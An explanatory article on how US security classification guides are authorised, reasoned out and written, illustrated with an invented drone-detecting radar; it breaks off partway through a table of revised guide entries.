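# Security classification guides: how a government decides which facts about a technology are secret

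## What a security classification guide is and who may issue one

A security classification guide is a document in which an authorised official of the United States government lists which facts about a program are secret, how secret each one is, why, and until when. The program might be a weapon, a satellite, a method of codebreaking or a line of research. Anyone in government or at a contractor who later writes about the program looks up the facts in the guide and marks the new document to match. The guide is an American instrument that depends on a small class of officials, the only ones who may declare a fact secret for the first time. In Britain, whoever writes a document ordinarily chooses its marking (Official, Secret or Top Secret) under a Cabinet Office administrative policy, and needs no individual grant of authority.

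The core of a guide is usually a table. The row below comes from an invented guide to Lantern, an invented radar that the army has bought to spot small drones.

| Element of information | Level | Reason | Declassify on | Remarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest distance at which Lantern detects a small drone | Secret | 1.4(g) | 1 March 2036 | The fact that Lantern detects small drones is unclassified. So is the phrase "beyond five kilometres", which the army has released. |

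The row means that the greatest distance at which Lantern can detect a small drone is secret, the middle of three levels. The reason, "1.4(g)", refers to a paragraph of a presidential order that covers the vulnerabilities and capabilities of systems. It applies here because an enemy who had the figure would know how close a drone could come before anyone noticed. The classification ends automatically on 1 March 2036, ten years after the official signed the guide. Under the remark, anyone may write that Lantern detects small drones and repeat the army's phrase about five kilometres, but only people with clearances may see the real number.

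Suppose an engineer at the company that builds Lantern writes up a test in which the radar lost sight of a drone at 8.4 kilometres, the limit of its range. She finds the matching row in the guide, marks her paragraph Secret, copies the date and names the guide as her source. She doesn't have to judge whether the number would help an enemy, because the official who signed the guide already has. A colleague drafting the sales brochure reads the guide's remark and gives the range only as "beyond five kilometres".

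### Three levels, and a category beneath them

That "1.4(g)" comes from the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which defines the classification levels in section 1.2. Information is Confidential if an official can reasonably expect its unauthorised disclosure to damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be "exceptionally grave". At every level the official must be able to identify or describe the damage. The order contains no scale for distinguishing serious damage from lesser damage, so two careful people could put Lantern's range at different levels. An official in significant doubt about the level must choose the lower one.

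Critics of the system think this looseness does harm. In *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (Knight First Amendment Institute, September 2026), Lauren Harper observes that the State Department will often approve a document for release, only for the CIA to insist that it stay secret. Harper wants Congress to have a task force write a strict definition of "damage to the national security", led by the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the National Archives office that oversees classification across the executive branch. Guides already provide a partial remedy, since they replace the loose wording with decisions about particular facts. But a guide helps only within the program it covers, and two agencies with two guides can still disagree.

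A fact that falls short of Confidential is unclassified, but that does not make it public. Law or policy restricts the handling and release of some unclassified information, which is called controlled unclassified information (CUI). The Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) lists privacy, proprietary business interests and law enforcement investigations as typical subjects. A separate executive order, number 13556, governs CUI. Information qualifies as CUI if a law, regulation or government-wide policy calls for safeguards, whereas the three classification levels require an official to foresee damage to national security. If a row in a guide is marked only "unclassified", an engineer may publish something that export law or a contract still restricts.

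Agencies have been slow to put the CUI system in place. They were supposed to issue their own policies by the end of 2020, but only about half had done so by the end of fiscal year 2024. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence gave 31 December 2029 as its target. At present, a CUI marking is not by itself a ground for refusing a request under the Freedom of Information Act. CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws* (2026) describes a legislative proposal that would allow the defense secretary to withhold such material. If Congress passed it, marking an item as CUI in a defense guide would come much closer to a decision to keep it secret, but officials would not have to meet the conditions for classifying it as Confidential.

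### Who may decide

Original classification is the initial decision that a piece of information needs protection in the interest of national security. Only an original classification authority (OCA), an official who holds that power in writing, may make it. The Lantern engineer performed derivative classification when she marked new material according to a guide, without making a new decision about secrecy. She could also have copied the marking from an older document that contained the same number. Derivative classifiers need a clearance and training every two years, but they don't need original classification authority. They must identify themselves on the document, by name and position or by a personal identifier, respect the original decision, and carry its markings forward.

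The President and Vice President hold original classification authority, and others receive it by written delegation. The President designates agency heads and certain other officials, and only these officials, the President and the Vice President can delegate Top Secret authority to subordinates. The senior official who runs an agency's classification program can also delegate Secret and Confidential authority, provided the agency head has given that official Top Secret authority. Each delegation names a person or position and is recorded with ISOO. Recipients cannot otherwise delegate their authority, and the order limits delegations to the minimum an agency needs. An official with authority at one level may also classify at the levels below.

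Some agencies have no original classification authority, and a newly created technology office might well be among them. Under the implementing rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Part 2001* (2010), the agency's head must request this authority from the director of ISOO with a specific justification. The director has 30 days to forward the request to the President, through the National Security Advisor, with a recommendation. A contractor or grantee without classification authority who produces information that seems to need classification must protect it as if it were classified and promptly send it to the agency that handles the subject and has authority to classify it. That agency has 30 days to decide whether to classify the information.

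According to the Information Security Oversight Office, 19 agencies reported 1,661 delegations of original classification authority for fiscal year 2024, with 694 at Top Secret, 963 at Secret and 4 at Confidential. The total is small for a government of this size, but the office considers it too high because it believes many of these officials do not need the authority for their agency's mission. Its inspectors visited five agencies that year. At one, several officials with the authority had not made a classification or declassification decision in over a decade and did not maintain a guide. At another, four officials held the authority and none had used it in nearly 15 years.

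Officials with original classification authority must take training every calendar year, including on how to avoid overclassification. Those who miss it are supposed to lose that authority until they complete it. Four of the inspected agencies could not prove that all their officials with this authority had taken the yearly course. An official who classifies something once in 15 years, and whose training has lapsed, is poorly prepared to make a classification decision that thousands of others will follow.

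The last government-wide count of classification decisions was for fiscal year 2017, when ISOO reported 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute article. That is roughly 840 repetitions for every original decision. These figures may be unreliable. ISOO stopped publishing them because the agencies' data were poor and inconsistent, and its inspectors later found an agency whose "hundreds" of classified documents were mostly email replies and forwarded copies. Many derivative decisions are also based on older documents rather than a guide. But even if the true ratio were a tenth of the reported one, nearly all marking would still be repetition, so it matters most to get the original decisions right.

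A guide matters more than any single marking because its errors spread to many documents. An engineer who stamps a paragraph Secret by mistake gets only that paragraph wrong. But if the guide classifies a fact needlessly, every test report, budget slide and email that mentions it will be wrong in the same way for ten years, and people can copy the error from those documents into new ones. Omitting a sensitive fact from the guide also does damage, though it is harder to see. Engineers who find nothing in the guide have to guess, and some will guess that a sensitive figure is free to publish.

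### What the official must establish first

An official with the right authority may classify information only if it meets all four conditions in Section 1.1 of the Obama administration's order.

1. An original classification authority is making the decision.
2. The United States government owns the information, controls it, or produced it or had it produced.
3. The information falls into at least one of the categories in section 1.4.
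4. The official determines that unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and is able to identify or describe that damage.

The second condition keeps a great deal of private knowledge out of reach, and it matters for any technology that companies build largely on their own, AI included. The third excludes less than one might expect. The categories are military plans, weapons systems and operations; information from foreign governments; intelligence activities, sources and methods, and cryptology; foreign relations; scientific, technological or economic matters relating to national security; programs for safeguarding nuclear materials or facilities; vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems, installations, infrastructures and projects; and weapons of mass destruction. A drafter who works on an advanced technology for a defense agency will nearly always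 find a category that fits. (The secrecy of nuclear weapon design rests on a separate statute, the Atomic Energy Act.)

So the fourth condition rules out most of the facts that cannot be classified, but the implementing rule is less strict than the order's wording suggests. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the official does not have to write down the damage when making the decision, but must be able to support the decision in writing later if somebody challenges it or demands access. This saves time, but it also means that an official can sign dozens of rows without writing down the harm for any of them. A careful drafter will write it down anyway. For Lantern, the sentence might be "An adversary could plan drone approaches that stay outside detection range until the last minute." If the drafter cannot think of such a sentence, the row probably fails the condition. Information supplied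 by a foreign government is an exception, because the order presumes that its unauthorised disclosure does damage.

The order also requires the official to leave information unclassified if there is significant doubt about the need to classify it. Two riders weaken what would otherwise be a strong presumption in favour of openness. The rule does not change the substantive criteria for classification, and it creates no rights that a court could review, so an outsider cannot sue on the ground that the official should have felt more doubt. Whether the rule has any effect depends on the habits of the officials and on the people who inspect them.

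Section 1.7 forbids officials to classify information, or keep it classified, as a way of hiding lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative mistakes, sparing a person, organisation or agency embarrassment, restraining competition, or holding back information that needs no protection. Whether the ban applies depends on the official's purpose. A report that Lantern missed half its targets would embarrass the army and also show an enemy where the radar is weak. An official may classify it to hide the weakness from an enemy, but not to spare the army embarrassment. Someone who sees only the finished guide will have trouble telling which reason was at work, which is another argument for writing the damage down.

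Under the same section, basic scientific research information "not clearly related to the national security" must stay unclassified. To classify such information, an official must show a clear relation, not a remote or speculative one. Research that has a clear relation can be classified, however fundamental it is, if it meets the other conditions. In fields such as cryptology, that relation can be clear from the start.

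A fact stays classified even if it leaks. If a newspaper printed Lantern's true range tomorrow, the engineer would still have to mark it Secret. The official must also decide when the secrecy will end, looking first for a suitable date or event within the next ten years. If there isn't one, the term is ten years, or up to 25 if the information will stay sensitive that long. Only facts that would clearly reveal human intelligence sources or key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction can start with a longer term, of up to 75 years.

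### Whether the order still holds

Nearly all of this rests on an executive order, so a President could replace it without Congress. Congress has mostly left classification rules to the President. It did pass the Reducing Over-Classification Act, which Obama signed in October 2010 and which the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* covers alongside the order. But Congress has never followed the advice of the Moynihan Commission, a bipartisan inquiry into government secrecy in the 1990s, to put the basic rules for classification into law.

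As of early December 2026, Executive Order 13526 remains in force and no successor has appeared. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) applied it as current law in *ISOO Notice 2026-04* (3 August 2026), on automatic declassification, and *ISOO Notice 2026-05* (17 August 2026), on appeals.

The staff of the National Security Council began to overhaul it in June 2022 and continued through 2024 without producing a new policy. In August 2025 ISOO's director told the President that the office was again working with the council's staff on improvements. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) presents structural reform of the system as central to that year's work by the board, an advisory body that Congress created to press for wider declassification. Anyone drafting a guide now will probably need to revisit it if a new order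 is issued, because every row cites a paragraph of section 1.4, and the new order could renumber those paragraphs or redraw the categories.

### What the rules require of a guide

Under section 2.2 of the order, every agency with original classification authority must prepare guides so that derivative classifiers mark information properly and consistently. The same section requires an official to approve each guide personally and in writing. That official must either run or supervise the program that the information belongs to, or be the agency's senior official for classification. He or she must also have authority to classify at the highest level that appears anywhere in the guide. The head of the Lantern program could sign the Lantern guide with Secret authority. If the guide had even one Top Secret row, such as one about a hidden weakness in the radar's software, someone with Top Secret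 authority would have to sign it. About 700 people across the government had that authority in 2024.

Section 2001.15 of the Code of Federal Regulations sets the minimum contents of a guide. A guide must identify its subject, the original classification authority (by name and position, or by a personal identifier), a contact for questions, and the date of issue or last review. It must also state "precisely the elements of information to be protected", with a classification level for each, any special handling instructions, a concise reason for classification that cites at least the category in section 1.4, and a date or event for declassification. It needs to list unclassified information only "when useful", so the Lantern remark about five kilometres is optional, although it is the most useful part of the page for the colleague with the brochure. The rule encourages, but does not require,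 consulting the people who will use the guide.

Agencies often fall short of these modest demands. In fiscal year 2024 the Information Security Oversight Office reviewed nine guides line by line. They came from the Commerce and State Departments and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds speculative military technology. Eight were deficient. Two lacked a signature or the proper original authority, two did not give a level for each element, and one did not properly specify dates or events for declassification. Nine guides from three agencies are too few to show much about the whole government. Still, anyone who relies on guides should worry that three of the nine gave no specific reasons for classification or were so lacking in authority that they left the decision to the user. An engineer with such a guide has to make an original classification decision without the authority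 to do so, which is what guides are meant to prevent.

A complete and properly signed guide can fail too, if the people who need it never see it. Agencies must distribute their guides widely enough for information to be marked uniformly, and must keep a list of the guides in use. At one agency that ISOO inspected, the guide complied with the rules, but none of the employees interviewed had heard of it. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produces maps and analyses imagery for the military and the intelligence services, has done more than most to avoid this problem. It has a single guide for the whole agency and, as it told the Public Interest Declassification Board in May 2025, has put the contents in an online portal that all its staff can search.

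## Choosing which facts to protect

Before the Lantern guide could include a row on detection range, someone had to pick that fact out of the thousands that a radar program produces. The Department of Defense's *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025) sets out a thirteen-step procedure for defense programs. In the first three steps, which are short, the official reads the manual, confirms that the information meets the legal conditions for classification, and searches an index of existing guides in case another official has already ruled on the same fact. Most of the thinking comes in the fourth step, when the official analyzes who already knows what and which facts give the United States an advantage.

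Arvin Quist's *Security Classification of Information* (1993), a treatise by a classification specialist at the Oak Ridge nuclear site in Tennessee, makes naming the exact fact the first step of any classification decision. This helps because an official can judge the harm of disclosing that the Lantern radar loses a small drone at 8.4 kilometres, but not the harm of disclosing "radar performance".

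### What others already know

Under the manual, an official must find out what people in the field have achieved, what they are attempting, and who they are to make a reasonable decision about whether to classify a technical fact. The official has to learn what has been published anywhere in the world, what Americans, friendly countries, and unfriendly countries each know but have not published, and how much of the unpublished American work foreigners have discovered.

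Lantern recognises a drone by the flicker its spinning rotor blades put on the radar echo. Engineers have described that effect in open journals for years, so there is no point in making it secret. Suppose Lantern's builders have also found a filter that distinguishes drones from birds in heavy rain, and that no paper describes anything like it. The filter is a candidate for protection, but the official still has to consider whether another American laboratory is about to publish the same idea and whether a rival already has it.

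Journals alone won't show an official what a rival already knows. In *Can the Information Be Controlled by the Government?*, a chapter of the same treatise, Quist recommends consulting a specialist who hears results informally, because they take many months to appear in print and a rival's specialists hear about them the same way. But if the subject matters to a rival's armed forces, the rival will probably classify its own results, and the official will need help from the intelligence agencies.

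Officials often lack adequate evidence about whether a rival already knows a fact. Quist borrows a rule from trade secret law, where a company doesn't have to prove that no competitor shares its secret. Under that rule, officials assume that a rival doesn't have the fact unless there is adequate proof that it does. The chapter *Balancing Information-Disclosure Risks and Benefits* quotes a 1966 defense rule that went further, directing officials in this position to "lean in the direction of security classification". This approach is sensible enough for a single fact, but over hundreds of facts, an official who has hardly looked into what rivals know will end up with a longer list of secrets than one who has looked hard. It also fits poorly with the order's rule that doubtful cases stay unclassified.

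A fact that one rival already knows may still be worth keeping secret from another. The Soviet Union mastered certain ways of enriching uranium long ago and would have learned little from the American versions. According to Quist, the United States kept those versions secret anyway because they would have been very valuable to countries without nuclear weapons that wanted them.

### Where the advantage comes from

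The official next decides how the program gives the United States an advantage and traces that advantage to particular facts. The manual lists eleven possible sources of advantage. The table applies most of them to Lantern, using invented facts.

| Source of advantage | Question for the official | Lantern fact that might need protection |
|---|---|---|
| Capability and performance | How would the figure help an enemy? | Greatest distance at which it detects a small drone |
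| Vulnerability | What makes the system fail, and could an enemy bring that about? | Flight patterns that the software mistakes for birds |
| Uniqueness | What does only the United States know? | How the rain filter works |
| Lead time | Which details would have got us here sooner? | The filter designs that failed |
| Surprise | Do others know we have this, and when will they find out? | Date and place of the first deployment |
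| Specifications | Does a requirement give away a goal or an achievement? | An unusually demanding receiver figure in a purchase order |
| Manufacturing method | Which production step is both unusual and essential? | A cheap way to make the antenna panels |
| Associations | Does a link to a person, company or program reveal something? | The name of a supplier that makes only one kind of processor |

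An appendix to the manual expands these headings into dozens of questions. The most useful may be "What are the things that really make this effort work?" An official who can answer it for Lantern will probably name the filter and two or three other items, and can leave most of the radar unclassified. Another question, which reflects a recent concern, is whether artificial intelligence could piece the capability together from scattered data.

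The same appendix has a checklist of more than a hundred kinds of information that may warrant protection, from accuracy and alert time to spare parts and test dates. Copying the checklist straight into a guide would be a misuse, because the official still has to identify the damage from disclosing each item. An enemy would usually learn nothing from the date of a Lantern test, but might learn a great deal if the test came a week after a new drone appeared on a battlefield.

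Some facts cannot be classified, however important they are to the program. An ordinary commercial part cannot be classified unless somebody has modified it to perform differently, even if the whole radar depends on it. However, the program's use of that part can be secret. For example, knowing that Lantern contains a particular commercial processor might reveal the frequencies on which the radar works.

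A government can also gain an advantage by letting a rival know a fact. One question in the manual is whether a performance figure would do more good as a show of force. A weapon can deter only rivals who know about it, and Quist mentions reports that the United States deliberately let the Soviet Union learn some details of its nuclear forces for this reason. The army's phrase about five kilometres may help Lantern in the same way, by warning drone pilots off without telling them the real limit.

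### Knowing that it works

The table omits two of the manual's eleven sources, the government's interest in a subject and the fact that it has a working result, because they contain no engineering. Either "the army is paying for research on this" or "it works" can be worth as much to a rival as a folder of drawings.

A rival's laboratories have many ideas, most of which will fail, and can afford to pursue only a few. Learning that the United States is interested in a technology helps the rival narrow the list. Learning that the technology works helps more, because the rival no longer risks spending years on something impossible, and a minister who would have refused to fund a long shot may fund an effort to catch up. As Alexander DeVolpi and colleagues wrote in a 1981 book on hydrogen bomb secrecy, "Remove the uncertainty about whether, and it is much easier to figure out how." Quist's *Information-Disclosure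 Risks and Benefits* lists ten ways in which disclosure can help a rival and puts these near the top, with the fact that an atomic bomb will work as the example. Quist also quotes a 1982 report by a National Academy of Sciences panel, which thought that a technology's existence was probably the most important fact about it.

Quist's list goes on to include the principle behind a result, the problems that are not obvious at the start, the methods that work, and the methods that don't. Knowing any of these saves a rival some searching. The United States spent about $10 million developing a warhead to attack hardened structures, and by one estimate from the 1970s, a rival that knew the successful approach could have built its own for about $2 million. Even confirming a number that a rival has already measured can help it, because its engineers can stop checking.

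A government's interest in a subject can reveal a weakness as well as an opportunity. If the army suddenly pays for research on drones that fly in heavy rain, a rival may conclude that Lantern cannot detect drones in those conditions. Ross Gunn, a Navy scientist, told a Senate committee in 1945 that secrecy was meant to keep the enemy from finding out both what you know and what you don't know.

The argument for hiding a program's existence depends on real doubt about whether the thing can be done. Nobody doubts that a radar can detect a small drone, so the Lantern guide leaves that fact unclassified. If Lantern had somehow tracked drones behind a hill, the official would have had to think much harder about revealing even that it could. The fact that a technology works is also hard to keep secret. A spy needs a great many drawings to copy a radar but can learn that it works from one conversation,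 and the first public use reveals this to everyone. The bombings of August 1945 showed the world that an atomic bomb was possible, although producing the material for one remained a hard problem.

### Whether the secret can hold

The manual's last analysis determines whether classification can protect the fact effectively, for how long, and whether some other means would work as well. Many facts pass every earlier test but fail this one.

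A fact that anyone can see from a public place can't be kept secret. Quist describes a nuclear weapon whose outer shape was secret, but which hung on the outside of an aircraft. Crews attached it behind a screen, then removed the screen, and the aircraft taxied off with the weapon in full view. Rivals can also take a product apart to learn how it was made, or calculate a figure from physics and published data. This is a serious problem for Lantern, because once the radar is in the field, a rival can fly cheap drones towards it and note when the defenders react. After enough flights, the rival will have a fair estimate of the radar's range.

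Whether a fact is worth classifying depends partly on how much work a rival would need to discover it. Quist thought classification might not be worthwhile if a rival could get the fact with about a year of one person's work. The leaders of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, set a much higher threshold. When they decided in 1945 what to reveal in an official history, they allowed facts that fifteen scientists, no more than five of them senior, could discover within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory. Quist knew of no other case in which anybody had specified the amount of work, and thought fifteen scientist-years still a reasonable test nearly half a century later. The test works only where the principles are known and the remaining work is routine, because nobody can say how many scientist-years an unexpected idea will take.

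How long a secret lasts depends largely on whether a rival has to steal it. The date of an invasion is arbitrary, so research won't reveal it, and Quist points out that commanders can change it if it leaks. It also stops being sensitive when the invasion begins. By contrast, a fact of nature has no built-in expiry and can't be changed after a leak, and anyone with a good laboratory may discover it.

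Experts have disagreed widely about how long secrets typically last. A Defense Science Board task force concluded in 1970 that classified information was unlikely to stay secure for five years and might well become known within one. Vannevar Bush, who directed American military research in the Second World War, had said that the claim that no secret lasts long was contrary to the facts, and cited years of successful secrecy about a method of detecting submarines. Quist quotes both in his chapter on the duration of classification and suggests considering how many people know the secret. He estimates that the chance of a spy passing it to a rival rises in proportion to that number. The chance of it getting out through careless talk among colleagues rises faster, roughly with the square of the number, because every new member of a project can talk to all the others.

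The 2036 date in the Lantern guide is when the law will stop treating the range as secret, not a forecast of when rivals will learn it. A patient rival with a supply of drones may have the figure by 2028.

### What a delay is worth

If secrecy only delays other countries, the official should estimate how long the delay would last. One way, according to the manual, is to consider how much sooner the program's own engineers would have finished if they had known certain details at the start. Quist likewise suggests starting from the effort the United States needed, since another advanced country would probably need about as much. A less advanced one would need more, unless it bought the expertise.

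In this simple hypothetical example, a rival needs 36 months to build a radar like Lantern unaided, and 20 months if it has one key fact from the beginning. Keeping the fact secret delays the rival by the full 16 months only if the secret holds until the rival finishes the radar.

Suppose the secret holds for 12 months. By then the rival has done 12/36 of the work on its own, and 24/36 remains. The whole job would take 20 months knowing the fact, so the remainder takes 24/36 × 20, or 13.3 months. The rival finishes after 12 + 13.3 = 25.3 months, which is 5.3 months later than if it had known the fact from the start. That delay is a third of the 16 months the official might have hoped for. Under these assumptions, each month of secrecy delays the rival by 16/36 of a month, a little under two weeks.

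The calculation assumes that the fact speeds up every part of the work equally, which is seldom true. Consider two variations with the same totals, 36 months without the fact and 20 with it. In the first, the fact identifies the right design and saves the rival from spending its first 16 months on designs that cannot work. In the second, the rival needs 18 months of ordinary engineering either way, then meets a manufacturing problem that takes 18 months to solve without the fact and 2 with it.

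| Secret holds for | Months gained if the fact helps evenly | Months gained if it spares early dead ends | Months gained if it solves a late problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.7 | 6 | 0 |
| 12 months | 5.3 | 12 | 0 |
| 24 months | 10.7 | 16 | 6 |
| 36 months | 16 | 16 | 16 |

Keeping a fact secret for a year delays a rival by a full year if the fact is which design works, but not at all if it is a manufacturing trick that the rival won't need until six months after the secret gets out. Facts about which direction to take are therefore worth protecting even briefly, while facts about late stages are worth protecting only if they will stay secret for a long time. Detailed production know-how often does stay secret that long, because there is a lot of it and it is hard to pass on.

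The value of delaying another country by a few months varies widely. Quist reports the view that delays to the uranium enrichment programs of Brazil and South Africa, caused partly by classification, gave leaders who opposed nuclear weapons more time to gain power and end the programs. The size of America's lead also matters. Secrecy can preserve a long lead that rests on an unusual idea, because rivals are less likely to find that idea independently. A short lead in a mature technology will soon disappear even if the work is kept secret. A country that is slightly behind usually does better to keep its work open, so that its own engineers can catch up.

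### What secrecy costs the program

The manual's analyses don't cover the drawbacks of secrecy for the program itself, and the legal conditions for classification don't require officials to consider them. Quist treats weighing these drawbacks against the benefits of secrecy as something good classifiers do anyway. President Carter's 1978 order did require officials to weigh the public interest when making some declassification decisions, but judges began to second-guess the results in Freedom of Information Act cases, and the Reagan administration's 1982 order dropped the test.

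When work is classified, new engineers have to wait for clearances, and some good ones prefer jobs where they can publish. Colleagues who could have spotted a mistake never see the work, and a question that would have taken one phone call has to wait for a secure room. Few companies want to bid on classified contracts. In one purchase that Quist describes, a cleared contractor charged about $1,800 a unit for something that an uncleared one would have supplied for $854 or less. One defence organisation paid ten times as much to ship classified hardware as unclassified. These figures are decades old and come from single cases, so they show only that the premium can be large. Britain's Ministry of Defence estimated that classification adds 5 percent or more to the cost of a whole contract.

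ISOO estimated that classification cost agencies across the government $18.39 billion in fiscal year 2017 and private companies another $1.49 billion. Government spending on classification had almost doubled since 2009, according to FCW's *Why it's time for a major tech overhaul of the classification system* (2018). The official cannot tell from these totals what one more row in the Lantern guide would cost. The first secret in a program is the expensive one because it requires guards, safes and clearances. Once those are in place, the next secret looks nearly free, and a drafter who thinks only about the budget will add it. That drafter will overlook the slower work and the missing advice, which don't appear in any budget.

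Officials can weigh those losses against the delay to the rival. In the illustration, suppose classifying the fact slows Lantern's own engineers by three months. If the secret holds for a year and helps evenly, the American lead still grows by 2.3 months. If it holds for only six months, the lead shrinks slightly.

Officials rarely have such exact numbers in real cases, so Quist proposes standards of proof modelled on those used in court. In an area crucial to national security, the official classifies a fact unless certain beyond a reasonable doubt that releasing it would not help an adversary. In a very important area, the official leaves a fact unclassified if the benefits of openness outweigh the risks beyond a reasonable doubt. If the fact has major commercial or scientific uses, the benefits need only clearly outweigh the risks. In an area of ordinary importance, the official classifies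 a fact if the risks outweigh the benefits at all, but if the fact matters to public debate, the risks must clearly outweigh the benefits. Quist would also ignore trivial damage, because keeping any secret takes resources.

The scheme's obvious weakness is that the official also decides which areas are crucial. Still, it is useful because it makes people justify secrecy. If Lantern's rain filter could prevent collisions between birds and airliners, anyone who wanted the army to keep it secret would have to explain why.

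For each remaining fact, the official notes which legal category applies and chooses a classification level. The executive order offers little help with choosing the level, but the Department of Defense manual has a rough scale. Disclosure that would stop a system from performing one or more of its primary functions points to Confidential. Losing a significant proportion of those functions points to Secret, and a catastrophic loss points to Top Secret. Lantern has one main function, and drone operators who know its range can evade it until the last minute, so Secret is defensible for that fact. Taken literally, even the standard for Confidential is high, and a fact whose disclosure would only inconvenience the army doesn't meet it.

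### Starting broad

The best argument for classifying broadly at first and narrowing later is that early in a program, the official knows least about which facts will matter. Classifying too much is also easier to correct than classifying too little, because the army can release a secret later but can't take back a publication. The manual makes a similar allowance for military operations, where there may be good reason to classify more at the beginning than will be necessary later. For example, a unit's planned location matters a great deal until the unit arrives and much less afterwards.

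The objection to classifying broadly at first is that the breadth tends to persist. Quist advises leaving a fact's status unchanged when the risks and benefits are too uncertain to compare, so the same doubt that should have kept a fact open at first keeps it secret once it is in a guide. Declassification also takes skilled people, who are usually busy. John Foster, a former head of defense research, told the Senate in 1974 that earlier schemes for automatic declassification had disappointed partly because program managers lacked staff competent to judge their material and so exempted it. Officials also don't readily see the problem as their own. *A Proposal to Reduce Government Overclassification* (2014) describes a common attitude among them that overclassification is widespread but doesn't happen much in their own office.

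Each side is right about a different kind of fact. A broad guide does little lasting harm where an event will end the need for secrecy, as the start of an operation does. Technical facts often have no such event, so a row added "for now" can easily last the full term. The official can set an end point when writing the row, instead of relying on a later review to narrow the guide. The manual allows an event to end classification if others can verify the event independently and the row also has a latest date. For example, the flight patterns that Lantern mistakes for birds could stay secret until the army installs corrected software on every set, or until 1 March 2028, whichever comes first.

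## Writing the entries of a guide

Once an official has decided which fact to classify, at what level and until when, someone has to write the decision down so that a stranger will read it as the official meant it. The Department of Defense manual requires a table with seven columns and, under each classified line, three short statements. Here is a complete entry for Lantern's range, with the columns listed down the page.

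| Column or statement | Entry |
|---|---|
| Element of information | Greatest distance at which Lantern detects a small drone |
| Classification | Secret |
| Reason | 1.4(g) |
| Declassification date | 1 March 2036 |
| Dissemination controls | REL TO USA, AUS, GBR |
| CUI category | (blank) |
| Remarks | Covers measured, calculated and estimated figures |
| Value | Drone pilots who don't know the range can't tell when the defenders have seen them. |
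| Damage | An adversary could plan drone approaches that stay outside detection range until the last minute. |
| Unclassified | "Lantern detects small drones beyond five kilometres." |

### The seven columns

The other columns are useless if the element of information is vague. The manual requires wording clear enough to prevent mistakes and narrow enough that users needn't phone the program office for a ruling. A sample element in NASA's *Handbook for Writing Security Classification Guides (SCG)* (2014), "Specific details on sensitive aspects of joint projects", marked Confidential, fails both requirements. Despite the word "specific", the reader still has to decide which aspects are sensitive, which was the official's job.

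The classification column may contain only "Unclassified", "CUI" or one of the three classification levels. In the reason column, the drafter cites a paragraph of section 1.4 of the executive order, or leaves the entry blank if the element is unclassified.

The declassification date must normally fall within the 25-year limit. Exemptions need the approval of the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP), except those for human sources and weapons of mass destruction. The official chooses the date based on how long the fact will stay sensitive, whatever its classification level. The hour of a raid may be Top Secret but useless to an enemy the next morning, while a manufacturing method classified as Secret may need protection for 20 years. The official can also set an earlier date for lowering the fact's classification level.

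Drafters must choose between a fixed declassification date and a rolling term, which starts afresh with each new piece of information. Under NASA's handbook, the term runs from the day someone first records the information. In its example, a guide issued in September 2011 classifies weak points in a security fence for five years. Staff discover one in August 2013, so it stays classified until August 2018. A rolling term works well for facts that keep arising, but it would work badly for Lantern's range, a single fact that many people will write down. If the term were ten years, a 2026 test report would be declassified in 2036, while a 2034 report containing the same number would stay secret until 2044.

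Dissemination controls limit which cleared people may receive the information. "REL TO USA, AUS, GBR" lets the army share the range with cleared Australians and Britons, who might be operating the radar alongside American troops. A stricter control, NOFORN, prohibits release to any foreign national. The CUI column names the category of any controlled unclassified element, such as export-controlled information. Remarks are free text and are most useful for settling borderline cases, such as whether the entry covers an engineer's rough estimate of the range.

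### Value, damage and what people may say openly

The defense manual is stricter than the government-wide rules about recording the harm that disclosure would do. Defense officials must write down that harm for every classified entry, along with the value of the information and a way to discuss it openly. If no open wording is possible, the drafter writes "N/A".

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency devised these statements when it rewrote its guides in 2016 and 2017. In an article by the Federation of American Scientists, Mark Bradley, then the director of ISOO, said the unclassified paraphrase was especially useful because it shows people how they might use the information in an open document. He expected that alone to reduce overclassification, but doubted that every agency could easily copy the method. The mapping agency has a narrow mission and a strong need to share its products,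 whereas the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency are more decentralised.

The value and damage statements also help because people rarely describe a fact in the guide's own words, a problem the element column can't solve. Suppose a soldier writes that Lantern "gave us about 40 seconds' warning" of a drone flying at a known speed. The sentence contains no distance, but a reader can calculate one by multiplying the speed by the time. Someone who has read the statements is more likely to notice this.

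But drafters can satisfy the requirement with boilerplate. The manual's table of recurring themes in intelligence work gives sample statements for most of them, and two of its six rows have practically the same damage statement, that adversaries' countermeasures would reduce America's "decision advantage". Some generality is fair in a table of themes, but it would be a poor model for a guide. A drafter can check a damage statement by moving it to another row. If it fits there just as well, it probably doesn't identify any damage.

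### One level to a line

The manual bans ranges such as "Unclassified to Secret" because they leave the choice of level to the user. It also bans "at a minimum", because a line marked "Confidential at a minimum" sets no upper limit, and a nervous user can mark the same fact Top Secret without contradicting the guide. If a subject has facts at several levels, the drafter must write a separate line for each level and make clear what separates them. These rules are a change from past practice, as the Department of Defense's *Information Operations (IO) Security Classification Guidance* (2005) gave a "classification range" for some items.

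Suppose the first draft of the Lantern guide has this line.

| Element of information | Level | Reason | Declassify on | Remarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lantern's performance in rain | Unclassified to Secret | 1.4(g) | 1 March 2036 | Classify according to sensitivity. |

An engineer and a budget analyst both need to mark the sentence "Lantern lost the drone once rainfall passed 30 millimetres an hour." The engineer realises that an enemy could wait for a downpour and marks it Secret. The analyst knows that rain weakens most radars, marks it Unclassified and puts it on a slide for a trade conference. Both have followed the guide, so a security officer would struggle to fault either of them.

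The drafter replaces the line with three.

| Element of information | Level | Reason | Declassify on | CUI category | Remarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fact that rain shortens the distance at which Lantern detects small drones, without figures | Unclassified | | | | |
| Procedures and equipment settings for testing Lantern in rain, without results | CUI | | | Export controlled | |
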